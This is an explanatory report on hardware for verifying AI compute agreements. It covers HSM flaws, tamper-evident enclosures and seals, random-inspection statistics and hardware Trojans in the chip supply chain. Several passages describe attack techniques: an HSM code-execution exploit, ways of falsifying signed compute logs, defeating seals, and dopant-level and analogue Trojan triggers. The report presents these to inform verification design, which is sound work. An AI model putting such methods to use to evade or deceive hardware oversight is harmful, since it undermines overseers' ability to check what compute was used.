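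Three years later, IBM had added two commands for bank cards with chips. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) showed that these exposed secret keys and PINs again. Anderson thinks this kind of failure is hard to stop, because payment companies such as Visa periodically required new commands, and each one could create a flaw in every bank's modules. Most other companies' modules were worse than IBM's.

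### Bugs behind the interface

In 2019 the security team at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, broke into a commercial HSM without touching it. *Tamper Resistance* identifies the HSM as a Gemalto SafeNet model. Its operating system used a Linux kernel released in 2009. The attack required control of the host but no password for the HSM. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities, all memory-handling errors in the HSM's software. One let the researchers run their own code inside the module. They could then copy every key, make new keys predictable and install a backdoor that survived a full firmware update.

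Surdhar (2019) reports in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* that the attack, first presented in Paris on 5 June 2019, used the PKCS #11 interface. The flaw was in the manufacturer's implementation of the PKCS #11 standard, not in the standard itself, and the manufacturer has since released a fix.

This HSM also let customers load their own programs, and the researchers used that feature to study it from the inside. An overseer might also want to load programs that run checks inside the module. But each added program makes an HSM more like a TEE, with more code that could contain an error.

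Overseers would also find it hard to look for such errors. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* explains that vendors rarely release HSM firmware, and often encrypt it with a key shared across a product line. An attacker who recovers that key can therefore see more of the code than a customer can. The essay also notes that many certified modules depend on start-up code that their certificates don't cover. A government buying HSMs for treaty work could probably demand the source code, though an ordinary customer can't.

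### When the cryptography fails

Flaws in cryptographic code are less common in high-end HSMs, but they have affected the smaller security chips in login keys, identity cards and TPMs. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German company Infineon generated RSA keys. For common key lengths, anyone with the public key could compute the private key without access to the device. Certified products had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

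Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, another Infineon flaw, in September 2024. The time the chip took for one step of signing varied slightly with a secret number, and an attacker could detect the difference in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attacker needed physical access, about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of measurement to recover the signing key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. Someone who had this equipment and a few minutes alone with an inspector's login key could copy the key and return it.

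808bits describes how self-tests required by the standard made a certified model of the YubiKey, a popular login key, weaker than the ordinary model. The tests left predictable data where the device needed random numbers.

After such a discovery, the overseer has to find every product that contains the faulty chip. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification records, found this laborious because the documents don't clearly show how certified products relate to each other. An overseer should therefore keep its own list of the chips in its HSMs, login keys and seals.

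### When the body fails

The most relevant recent example involves Entrust's nShield HSMs, in which a sealed HSM card sits inside a larger network appliance. Security testers found that someone with physical access could open the appliance and close it again without leaving a trace. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), a public vulnerability record from the Spanish cybersecurity agency, rates this flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity and explains that the intruder could remove the tamper label undamaged. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) adds that an intruder could then gain control of the board that manages the appliance's case.

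The testers did not get into the HSM card or reach its keys. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* stresses this, and says the company has issued a software update against the attack, which used a USB port on the front panel. It adds that the appliance belongs in a physically secure room, as FIPS 140 requires. Intel and AMD gave the same answer about their processors, and it has the same weakness here if the prover owns the room. A second barrier in the design kept the keys safe, but an inspector who relied on the tamper label would have found nothing wrong.

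The most common published attacks on high-end HSMs exploit flaws in the command interface and the code behind it. Anderson reached this conclusion in 2020 and also cites an older Luna module whose software contained a hidden way to authorise the export of live keys. According to the two later essays on Unmitigated Risk, the cryptography almost never breaks.

The record probably understates physical weaknesses, though. Ledger notes that HSMs are expensive and sit in secure places, so outsiders seldom test them. Ledger's team also looked for bugs using an emulator, a software imitation of the HSM, which is much cheaper than cutting through sensor meshes. Years of failed attempts on the 4758 are good evidence about that one design, but for most modules on sale today, nobody has published a comparable effort.

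### What an overseer could use one for

An HSM suits an overseer best when the overseer owns it. HSM designers assumed that the owner would be an honest organisation worried about thieves and a few dishonest employees, which describes a regulator or an audit firm fairly well. An auditor could keep the key it uses to sign reports in a module in its own building, and a registry could do the same with the key it uses to certify approved software.

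A hacking group known as Storm-0558 obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys after operational mistakes let the key leave an isolated environment, and used it to forge credentials that opened customers' email accounts. A key that an HSM refuses to export is much harder to lose this way. An intruder on the auditor's computer could still get the HSM to sign false reports, but only while the intruder had access, whereas a copied key keeps working until everybody stops accepting it.

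An HSM could also sign licences for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that requires occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep the chip running, with renewal depending on evidence that the owner has followed the rules. This would take few signatures, about one every six seconds if 100,000 GPUs each renewed weekly. But the scheme depends heavily on one signing key. Anyone who stole it could license every chip indefinitely, and if a faulty temperature sensor caused the HSM to erase the only copy, every chip would stop within a week. The regulator would therefore need backup modules in other buildings, which would give attackers more targets.

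A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each use of the key. Early banks divided a master key into two or three parts and gave them to different departments, but this often failed. Anderson reports that managers would hand all the parts to the visiting engineer to save trouble, and in one case a dishonest engineer had them type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Shared control works only if the holders report to different bosses and each has their own reasons to refuse.

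Dividing a key into parts that are all necessary also means that losing one part destroys the key. A threshold scheme avoids this. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates

f(x) = 7 + 3x (keeping only the remainder after division by 11)

The three parties receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two of these points determine the line, and the line gives the key, f(0) = 7. One point fits eleven lines, one for each possible key, so a party holding only one point learns nothing about the key. Real schemes work the same way with much larger numbers, and those that require three points use a curve instead of a line.

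The key is still briefly whole when the parties combine their shares, and someone could steal it then. Rival states would probably do better if each kept a separate key in its own HSMs and the chip counted valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for the guarantee processor, which would accept an update only if enough members of a pre-agreed group had authorised it.

The threshold also determines who can block a decision. With five parties and a threshold of three, any three can approve and any three can block. If two rival states must both sign, either can block. If the chips also need regular licences, each state could shut down the other's chips by declining to sign. Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change the rules for later updates. A majority could use this to remove the minority's vote, so such changes should probably need everyone's approval.

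### A protected key and a false report

Problems arise when the HSM belongs to the party under inspection, or signs data from that party's computers. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10^26 operations and requires developers to keep a daily log, signed by an HSM in their data centre. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but its logging software records 9 × 10^25. The host hashes the false log and sends the hash to the HSM, which signs it.

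The overseer then checks everything it can. The signature is valid, the certificate traces back to the right manufacturer, and an inspector finds the module sealed and its mesh unbroken, but the log is still false. The HSM received only the log's hash, and it has no connection to the GPUs through which it could count operations, so a better mesh or a Level 4 certificate would not help. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which discusses the modules that car makers build into vehicle computers, likewise warns that an HSM cannot make up for design flaws in the system around it.

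The signed log still has some value, because the developer can't secretly rewrite it later. Suppose the HSM numbers its signatures with an internal counter, like the one proposed for workload certificates, links each entry to the previous one by hash, and adds the time from its own clock. If a developer decided in June to hide a run that began in March, the accurate March entries would already describe it. A replacement log would have new numbers and June dates, so the developer would have to falsify entries from the day the run began.

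The counter has to be inside the HSM for this to work. Some cheaper computers keep such counters in a flash memory chip that uses a secret key to stop anyone from turning them back. *Hello Again* (2026) showed that a brief induced fault makes Winbond flash chips, including one in a retail laptop, reveal this key in about a second. An owner with the key could reset the counter and sign a cleaner history. The researchers believe that only new hardware can fix the flaw.

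To ensure that a log is true when the HSM signs it, the information must come from a source the developer doesn't control. The module could take its own measurements, for example from a power sensor inside the same sealed case, though the developer might then feed the sensor a misleading power supply. The guarantee processor places the checker and its key directly on the GPU's data path, which would make it much harder to deceive. But the alarmed box would then have to enclose a hot, expensive AI chip that technicians need to service, and a data centre would need thousands of these boxes.

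## Can tampering with thousands of AI servers be made visible?

Tampering can probably be made visible if outside inspectors can visit at short notice and cheating requires the owner to alter many machines. No one seems to have published tests of a complete tamper-proof enclosure around a current AI accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through even the best enclosures on the market. But inspectors don't need every enclosure to withstand attack. If an owner has altered 1% of its servers and each alteration leaves a mark, checking 300 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

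### Heat, cables and repairs

An HSM can be sealed in resin and a sensor mesh because it does little work and exchanges short messages with its host. An AI accelerator is much harder to enclose because a plastic mesh would trap its heat, which reaches 1,200 watts in Nvidia's B200. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. The alternative is to enclose the cooling plate too, but then the heat has to escape through the enclosure's wall.

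Air cooling requires holes in the enclosure wall, and an attacker could push a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Cables also have to pass through the enclosure wall, and somebody could tap them without touching the enclosure, so the data needs to be encrypted before it leaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast connections as obstacles to adapting existing anti-tamper designs, and reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

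Repairs may be the most awkward problem. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, an eight-GPU server has a 34% chance of needing at least one repair that year, and a 72-GPU rack has a 98% chance. Each repair gives a dishonest owner an excuse to open the enclosure. The builder could instead seal spare GPUs into the rack and never open it. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit Nvidia's 72-GPU racks better than Google's accelerators. Nvidia's racks connect their GPUs through central switches, while Google's accelerators sit in a grid where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

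All this has to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1 to 2% increase in cost, or 5% if a regulation required it. For a $30,000 GPU, 1 to 2% is $300 to $600, which would have to cover both the guarantee processor and the enclosure.

### Where to draw the boundary

| Boundary | Security | Maintenance | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Breaking in takes laboratory tools, but data leaving the chip needs encryption | Technicians can replace one chip without opening the others | Years, with the chipmaker's help |
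| Board or server | Can cover the CPU and its memory slots too | At the failure rate above, a third of servers need opening each year | Shorter, if the enclosure fits a standard server tray |
| Rack | Covers the cables between its GPUs, but one break-in exposes all of them | Nearly every rack needs opening each year unless it contains spares | Shorter again, because some racks follow an open standard |
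| Room or building | Covers everything, but staff work inside it | Repairs continue as usual, under observation | Shortest, because walls, guards and cameras mostly exist already |

The recent attacks on server processors are a strong reason to enclose at least the whole server. An enclosure around the GPU alone would not have stopped the interposers described earlier, which fit into the CPU's memory slots. Any scheme that relies on a confidential virtual machine therefore has to protect the CPU and its memory. The guarantee processor does not have this requirement because it makes its own observations of the GPU.

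Designers can also nest boundaries. To tamper with a sealed chip, an attacker needs something like a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that cuts and rewires circuits. Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure around the chip would make it harder to get such tools into place.

### Securing the room

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for a room-sized boundary. It was written by a non-profit task force that consulted security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and it sets out what a developer would need to protect its models from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The task force assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft and covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

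Its rules for buildings draw on those for rooms where American agencies handle intelligence secrets. Machines with access to the protected models must be kept in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Motion sensors monitor the room, and guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how secrets are stored there. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need metal shielding against stray radio signals.

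For accelerators, the draft asks for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory as well as the part that stores keys. The protection must detect tampering and may respond by erasing data, but each company chooses the mechanism. The draft also asks companies to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, and to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short, partly because commercial designs aren't meant to defend against physical attacks. They urge developers to press chipmakers for this protection now, while the designs can still change.

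An overseer could not rely on such a building as it stands, because the developer employs the guards and its own security chief approves the facility. A developer could meet every requirement in the draft and still fit interposers to its own servers. But a room with few doors and a record of every entry would be much easier for outsiders to watch, if they could post their own people there.

Verifiers might have trouble installing cameras because the draft bans cameras and wireless devices from Red Zones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that five of eight proposals for international AI agreements include tamper-proof cameras. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a possible way around this for other equipment, in which the verifier's radio and sound sensors would send nothing out of the building except an alarm. A camera could perhaps store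 its pictures in a sealed box on site, which both sides would open only after an alarm.

### Seals

The DDRop interposer takes minutes to install and presumably not much longer to remove. Even if inspectors arrive without warning, an owner might have time to take it out before they reach the server. A seal on the server's case would help because opening the case would leave a mark that inspectors could still find months later.

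*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit where Cankaya works, suggests setting the verifier's own devices in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would photograph the particles at installation and compare the pattern on later visits. To open a device unnoticed, an attacker would have to reproduce the random pattern. Inspectors could apply the same resin to the screws of a server case.

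MIRI also designed a cheap enclosure for a pod of eight racks, mainly to stop hidden transmitters from sending data past the verifier's network taps. The enclosure is sheet metal with service doors, and cables, air and water enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends. A glass plate under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled up from below. MIRI estimates that the parts, including filters, jammers and sensors, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The design exists only on paper and came from three weeks of research. It also depends on guards and inspections, which could cost more than the enclosure.

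Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals of the kind used to monitor nuclear materials, and the testers who opened Entrust's appliance removed its tamper label without damaging it. Petrie and Aarne argue that it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, especially if inspectors combine several kinds of seal with cameras. But Cankaya points out that a state can practise on copies in secret until its method is reliable. It would still have to defeat every layer at once on every server it altered.

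Seals also can't show whether a GPU that a technician legitimately removed is the same one that came back. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a program that identifies GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences. It makes the many processing blocks on a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they get through differs from one GPU to the next. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run of about three seconds identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs was always right. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives ageing, transport or changes in temperature. The fingerprint also wouldn't reveal an interposer in the CPU's memory slots, because the GPU would be unchanged.

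### Walls that contain a key

Seals don't stop an owner from using a stolen signing key between inspections. One remedy is to derive the key from random manufacturing differences in the enclosure itself, using a physically unclonable function (PUF).

The enclosure's wall contains a mesh of fine conductors. No two meshes are manufactured exactly alike, so measuring the electrical properties of many points on a mesh gives a unique pattern. When the device starts, it measures the mesh, turns the pattern into a key and uses the key to unlock its stored secrets, including the one that signs attestations. If somebody has drilled through the wall while the power was off, the pattern is different and the key is wrong, so the secrets stay locked and the device can't sign anything. O'Gara and colleagues emphasise that this needs no battery, unlike an HSM's alarm. The electronics must tolerate small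 changes from heat and age but still detect a small hole.

Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas an attack on a running device requires a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure probably needs an active alarm as well. They add that the key has to be in ordinary circuits while the device uses it, where a probe or laser could read it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the mesh.

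Radio waves can also reveal tampering with an enclosure. A transmitter fills the case with a signal, and a receiver records the reflections, which change when someone opens a panel or inserts a tool. This might suit a whole server better than wrapping it in mesh, because air can still flow through. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) identifies two difficulties. The signal has to reach every part of the case, and an attacker could build a replica to learn which intrusions go undetected. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of an earlier radio prototype used only metal probes.

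Cost is another barrier for a data centre with thousands of servers. Götte and Scheuermann write that the best meshes require special manufacturing processes, which make them expensive and hard for others to reproduce. They used cheap standard components to build a circuit that monitors meshes. The circuit is meant for HSMs and similar devices, but anyone making enclosures for AI servers would need something like it.

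At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says its product prevents changes to chips even at the scale of nanometres. There appear to be no public test results to support this claim. Happel, who works at TamperSec, demonstrated a tamper mesh at a San Francisco event in June 2025.

### Enclosures that disable the chip

Tamper evidence can't stop a government that has decided to leave a treaty and no longer cares about getting caught. It could break open every enclosure in a week and use the GPUs without restrictions. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that promises about future use need an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can bypass the rules.

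Erasing the signing key would not stop the GPU from computing. The enclosure could also erase something the GPU needs to run, such as its firmware, but a state that stole one copy of the firmware could revive all its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, and tiny one-way switches that would permanently spoil its circuits. Capacitors could be added to existing products, but the switches are built in during manufacture and so require a new chip.

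*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas conference talk, describes a cruder approach. The speaker's team tried to destroy Nvidia's P100, an older GPU, with small explosive charges. Of eight tests with different arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose and three had little or no clear effect. The speaker considers the best arrangement practical, but acknowledges that owners would need permits, trained staff and safe containers. Insurers also seem unlikely to accept thousands of explosive devices in a data centre.

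The obvious objection to all of these methods is that accidents could trigger them. If 12,500 enclosures each held eight $30,000 GPUs and had a one in 1,000 chance per year of going off by mistake, the owner would lose about 12 servers a year. They would be worth around $3 million, or 0.1% of the price of all the GPUs, and many owners could accept that. The bigger danger is a fault that affects every enclosure at once, such as a cooling failure or a bug in the sensor's software. Ordinary events can look like attacks, as happened with the HSMs that arrived dead after cold flights.

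Rival states would also worry about sabotage. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the alarm and its response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having several anti-tamper mechanisms check and trigger one another. Requiring two sensors to agree before the chip is destroyed would reduce accidental destruction, but an attacker could then prevent destruction by fooling only one of them.

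For verification, it seems better for an enclosure that detects tampering to erase its keys but leave the GPU unharmed. After an inspection, the owner could have the enclosure resealed and registered again. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each device regularly report that all is well, so that inspectors know to visit any that stop reporting.

### Why detection may be enough

Early proposals set a very high standard. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which introduced the idea behind the guarantee processor, called for a check that nobody could bypass, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering. A year later, Petrie and Aarne asked for less. They think tamper evidence is enough to check what chips have already done, as long as tampering with many devices would be noticed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting on verifying AI development, similarly calls for enclosures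 that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them.

Cankaya explains why this could work between rival states. A spy trying to steal a secret can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. A treaty member that wants to cheat while appearing to comply is in the opposite position, because a single discovery exposes it. If d is the chance of getting caught, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

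d × C > G

Random inspections can make d large at a modest cost. If the owner has altered a fraction p of its servers, a randomly chosen server is clean with probability 1 − p. All k inspected servers are clean with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one altered server is

d = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Servers inspected (k) | Chance if 1% are altered | Chance if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
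| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The number of servers inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the site, as when auditors rerun a sample of declared jobs. If seals preserve the evidence, inspectors can also spread the checks out over time, and six servers a week comes to about 300 a year.

Inspectors must choose servers at random, in a way the owner can't predict or influence. If the owner can say that a chosen server is away for repair, it will say so about the altered ones. The inspectors also need a complete list of servers, because they can't choose one that isn't on it. Ansari compares a registry of AI chips to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material.

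The inspectors also have to recognise tampering when they see it. If they notice it with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With 1% of servers altered and inspectors who miss half of the alterations, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of detecting tampering instead of 95%, and it takes about 600 to reach 95%. If the owner has a method that leaves no visible trace, q is zero and no number of inspections will detect it.

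MIRI describes inspections ranging from a quick look, through opening a server or X-raying its parts, to taking hardware apart destructively. More thorough inspections are more likely to detect tampering, but fewer of them can be done. Tearing down ten racks would destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, and if 1% of racks were altered, the chance of finding one would be less than 10%. It probably makes sense to check the seals on hundreds of servers and dismantle only a few parts, chosen at random or because something looked wrong.

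The formula gives a high chance of detection only if cheating requires altering many machines, and how many depends on the rule. At the 100,000-GPU site from the earlier examples, hidden work totaling 10^26 operations in a year would occupy about 3% of the capacity, or roughly 400 of the 12,500 servers. If each of those servers needed an interposer, 300 inspections would almost certainly find at least one. If the limit were 10^24 operations, four servers would be enough to reach it, and the same inspections would have about a 9% chance of finding any of them.

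One altered server is enough to forge a safety test, and 300 random inspections would find it 2.4% of the time. But the auditor only needs to check the server that runs the test. It could pick that server at random just before the test, examine it and seal it until the test is over.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If one untampered server in 1,000 has a seal that looks broken because of a careless technician or a bad batch of resin, a round of 300 inspections has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A cheating owner will also blame such faults, but Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every one as cheating. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a clear answer. For cases that remain unclear, Koopmanschap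 and Barten add the last resort of switching the machines off and continuing to check that they stay off.

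## How could the hardware be compromised before it is installed?

Anyone who designs, makes, certifies or ships a chip could leave a hidden flaw in it. The seals and inspections described above would not reveal it, because nobody altered the chip after installation. Spies have tampered with equipment in transit and tried to steal factory keys. Researchers have built hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits, but nobody seems to have publicly confirmed one in a product. A laboratory can find many Trojans by taking a chip apart, but it cannot tell whether somebody at the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's key.

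Both sides of an agreement have reason to distrust the hardware. A developer that buys foreign chips may fear that the supplier's government can use back doors to spy on its models or switch off its machines. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about such back doors in 2025. A verifier may fear that a chip made in the developer's own country will sign whatever attestations that country's government wants.

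### From design to rack

Chip designers such as Nvidia mostly don't own advanced factories. They buy some circuit blocks from other firms, combine them with their own using commercial design software, and send the finished layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips for many customers. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, notes that an outside design house may produce the layout. After manufacture, the chips are packaged, loaded with keys and firmware, and delivered.

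| Step | Who could act | What they would gain | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in circuit designs | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | A flaw in every chip that uses the block | Research only |
| Design software | The software company, or an intruder | A flaw in any design that passes through the software | Hypothetical for chips |
| Foundry | An employee with access to layouts, or the foundry's government | A flaw in every chip made from the altered layout | Research only |
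| Packaging and board assembly | Factory staff or subcontractors | An added or swapped part in chosen machines | Alleged, never confirmed |
| Key provisioning | Anyone who loads, stores or certifies device keys | False reports without the chip | Confirmed break-in, at a SIM card maker |
| Firmware signing | Holders of the signing key, or a government that can compel them | Malicious firmware that chips accept as genuine, even after sale | Confirmed thefts of signing keys |
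| Shipping | Couriers, resellers, repair depots, intelligence agencies | Altered machines for a chosen customer | Confirmed, for network equipment |

None of the confirmed cases involves AI chips. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, fitted surveillance implants and sent the boxes on to their buyers. Other Snowden documents describe a British and American operation to steal the secret keys that Gemalto loaded into SIM cards. Gemalto concluded in 2015 that the operation had probably happened but had not led to a massive theft of keys.

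A manufacturer can also be complicit. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to other governments for decades. Guarding deliveries would not have protected its customers, because the company itself supplied the rigged machines.

In the best-known allegation, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips during the assembly of server boards for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. There also seems to be no public case of corrupted chip-design software. The closest parallel is from 2015, when attackers distributed altered copies of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into iPhone apps without the developers noticing.

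NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing, and the risk of eavesdropping on a chip's emissions mainly in use. It also considers how adversaries could collude. For example, a foundry employee may not know which of a chip's billions of transistors check signatures, but somebody at the design company could point them out.

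Petrie and Aarne warn that if technicians add guarantee processors to finished AI chips, somebody could divert some of the chips first. Diversion would be harder if the foundry made the chip and processor on the same piece of silicon. Repairs also put the hardware at risk for years, since depots routinely reprogram parts and an unauthorised change is easy to hide among legitimate ones.

### How a hardware Trojan works

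A typical Trojan has a trigger and a payload. The payload does the damage, perhaps by leaking a key or skipping a security check, and the trigger keeps it dormant until the attacker wants it. Suppose the trigger is a 64-bit number that only the attacker knows. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting it.

An attacker can insert a Trojan without adding any circuitry. Transistors depend on dopants, which are traces of other elements added to the silicon. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed, in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, changing the dopants in a few existing transistors so that parts of a circuit always gave the same output, while the wiring and visible shapes stayed the same. They applied this to a random-number generator based on one of Intel's. The modified generator's output still looked random, but an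 attacker who knew about the change had far fewer possibilities to try. A chip with such a generator might create signing keys that its manufacturer could guess.

A2, a hardware Trojan that University of Michigan researchers presented in 2016, uses an analogue trigger about as small as one logic gate. Each time a nearby wire switches on, a capacitor gains a little charge, which leaks away during normal use. If a program makes the wire switch very rapidly, the charge builds up until it flips a stored bit that gives the program full control of the processor. Ordinary design checks treat signals as ones and zeros, so they cannot represent a capacitor's gradual build-up of charge. The researchers had a processor manufactured with A2 inside, and an ordinary program could trigger it.

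An attacker at the foundry would have to add a Trojan to another company's finished layout. EEJournal reports that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology showed that this is possible. Their work demonstrates what a capable insider could do, but it is little evidence of how often anyone has tried. A well-made Trojan would be hard to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance.

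### Looking for a Trojan

| Method | Result in tests | Time and equipment | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron-microscope images compared with the layout | All 24 swapped cells found, but some lookalike cells cannot be told apart | 5 to 27 hours of analysis per chip, plus preparation and imaging | Destroyed |
| Electrical fingerprint | 93.2% of tampered readings caught, with 1% false alarms | Minutes per device | Survives |
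| Factory measurement data | No rate stated | Uses measurements from production | Survives |
| X-ray imaging with a particle accelerator | No rate stated | Access to a synchrotron | Survives |
| Full laboratory teardown | Strong evidence, no single rate | Days to weeks per device | Usually destroyed |

A laboratory compares a chip with its layout by milling or etching away material and photographing the structures underneath. Much of a digital chip consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical job. An attacker can swap one cell for another of the same size, so the inspector looks for cells that don't match the layout.

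*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reused images from a 2023 study in which another team had swapped six cells in each of four chips. The chips were made with processes ranging from 90 nanometres down to 28, with smaller numbers meaning finer features. The 2023 method found only three of the six swaps in the 28-nanometre chip and raised 343 false alarms there, but it found every swap in the other three chips.

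The newer method compares the positions of the metal contacts in each cell. It found all 24 swaps and cut the false alarms at 28 nanometres to 91. At 65 nanometres it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the older method, because bright specks in the images looked like contacts. The analysis ran on a laptop and took two to four hours of a person's time per chip.

But the 2023 team had chosen its swaps more or less at random, and a clever attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in every library they examined. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical contact patterns, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell the two cells apart. Yet the cells in each pair did opposite things. For example, an inverter turns a one into a zero, while its lookalike passes the one through unchanged.

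Microscope techniques that reveal dopants might separate some of these pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly across a whole chip. They also expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. Current AI accelerators use processes well below 28 nanometres, so we can't tell from one 28-nanometre library how well the method would work on them.

Electrical fingerprinting is much faster because it only measures the power a chip draws while running a standard program. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,600 readings from an untampered microcontroller, a small, simple computer chip, to flag unusual readings. Their 93.2% result is for a version that combined four kinds of tampering. When they tested each kind separately, the model caught every reading from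 a version with a rare trigger, about half of those from a version with a single output bit changed, and none from a version with a hidden command that the test program never used.

This was also an easy setting. The experiment simulated the tampering in firmware, on one device, in one session, so it didn't test whether normal differences between chips would hide a Trojan. If a regulator screened 100,000 AI chips with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 1,000 good ones. If laboratory analysis took a week per chip, one team would need about 19 years to clear them.

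A foundry also measures its wafers, the discs of silicon that it cuts into chips, many times during production. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) describes an IBM method that uses those measurements to look for tampering without harming the chip. The US Defense Department has a similar strategy called quantifiable assurance, which a US Air Force document describes as relying on data that commercial manufacturers' processes already produce. These checks could expose a rogue employee at an honest foundry, but a dishonest foundry could edit the data.

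SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports a proposal made at a NIST event to link the records of each manufacturing step cryptographically. These records would help trace a bad batch. They would show who handled a wafer, but not whether that person tampered with it. At the same event, Google and Microsoft staff said that cloud companies have to verify that incoming chips are authentic and cannot do this alone.

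*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique protects well enough. Cankaya and colleagues take this conclusion to apply to highly capable attackers, whose options include malicious bought-in designs, dopant changes and swapping the silicon during packaging. Nobody can patch these after the chip is in use. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral inspection bodies and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. They also recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would matter most. For AI oversight, this is a reason to spend most of the inspection budget on the parts that sign reports.

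### Open designs and what the factory made

If a chip's design is public, the overseer and the developer can both look for deliberate flaws. OpenTitan, which Google and others started, is an open design for a root of trust. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is an open root-of-trust block for building into larger data-centre chips. The Czech company Tropic Square makes a security chip with an openly documented design. Gloria Z reports that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. That is encouraging, but a laptop's security chip is far smaller than an AI accelerator, and two governments hostile to each other have never both had to trust one.

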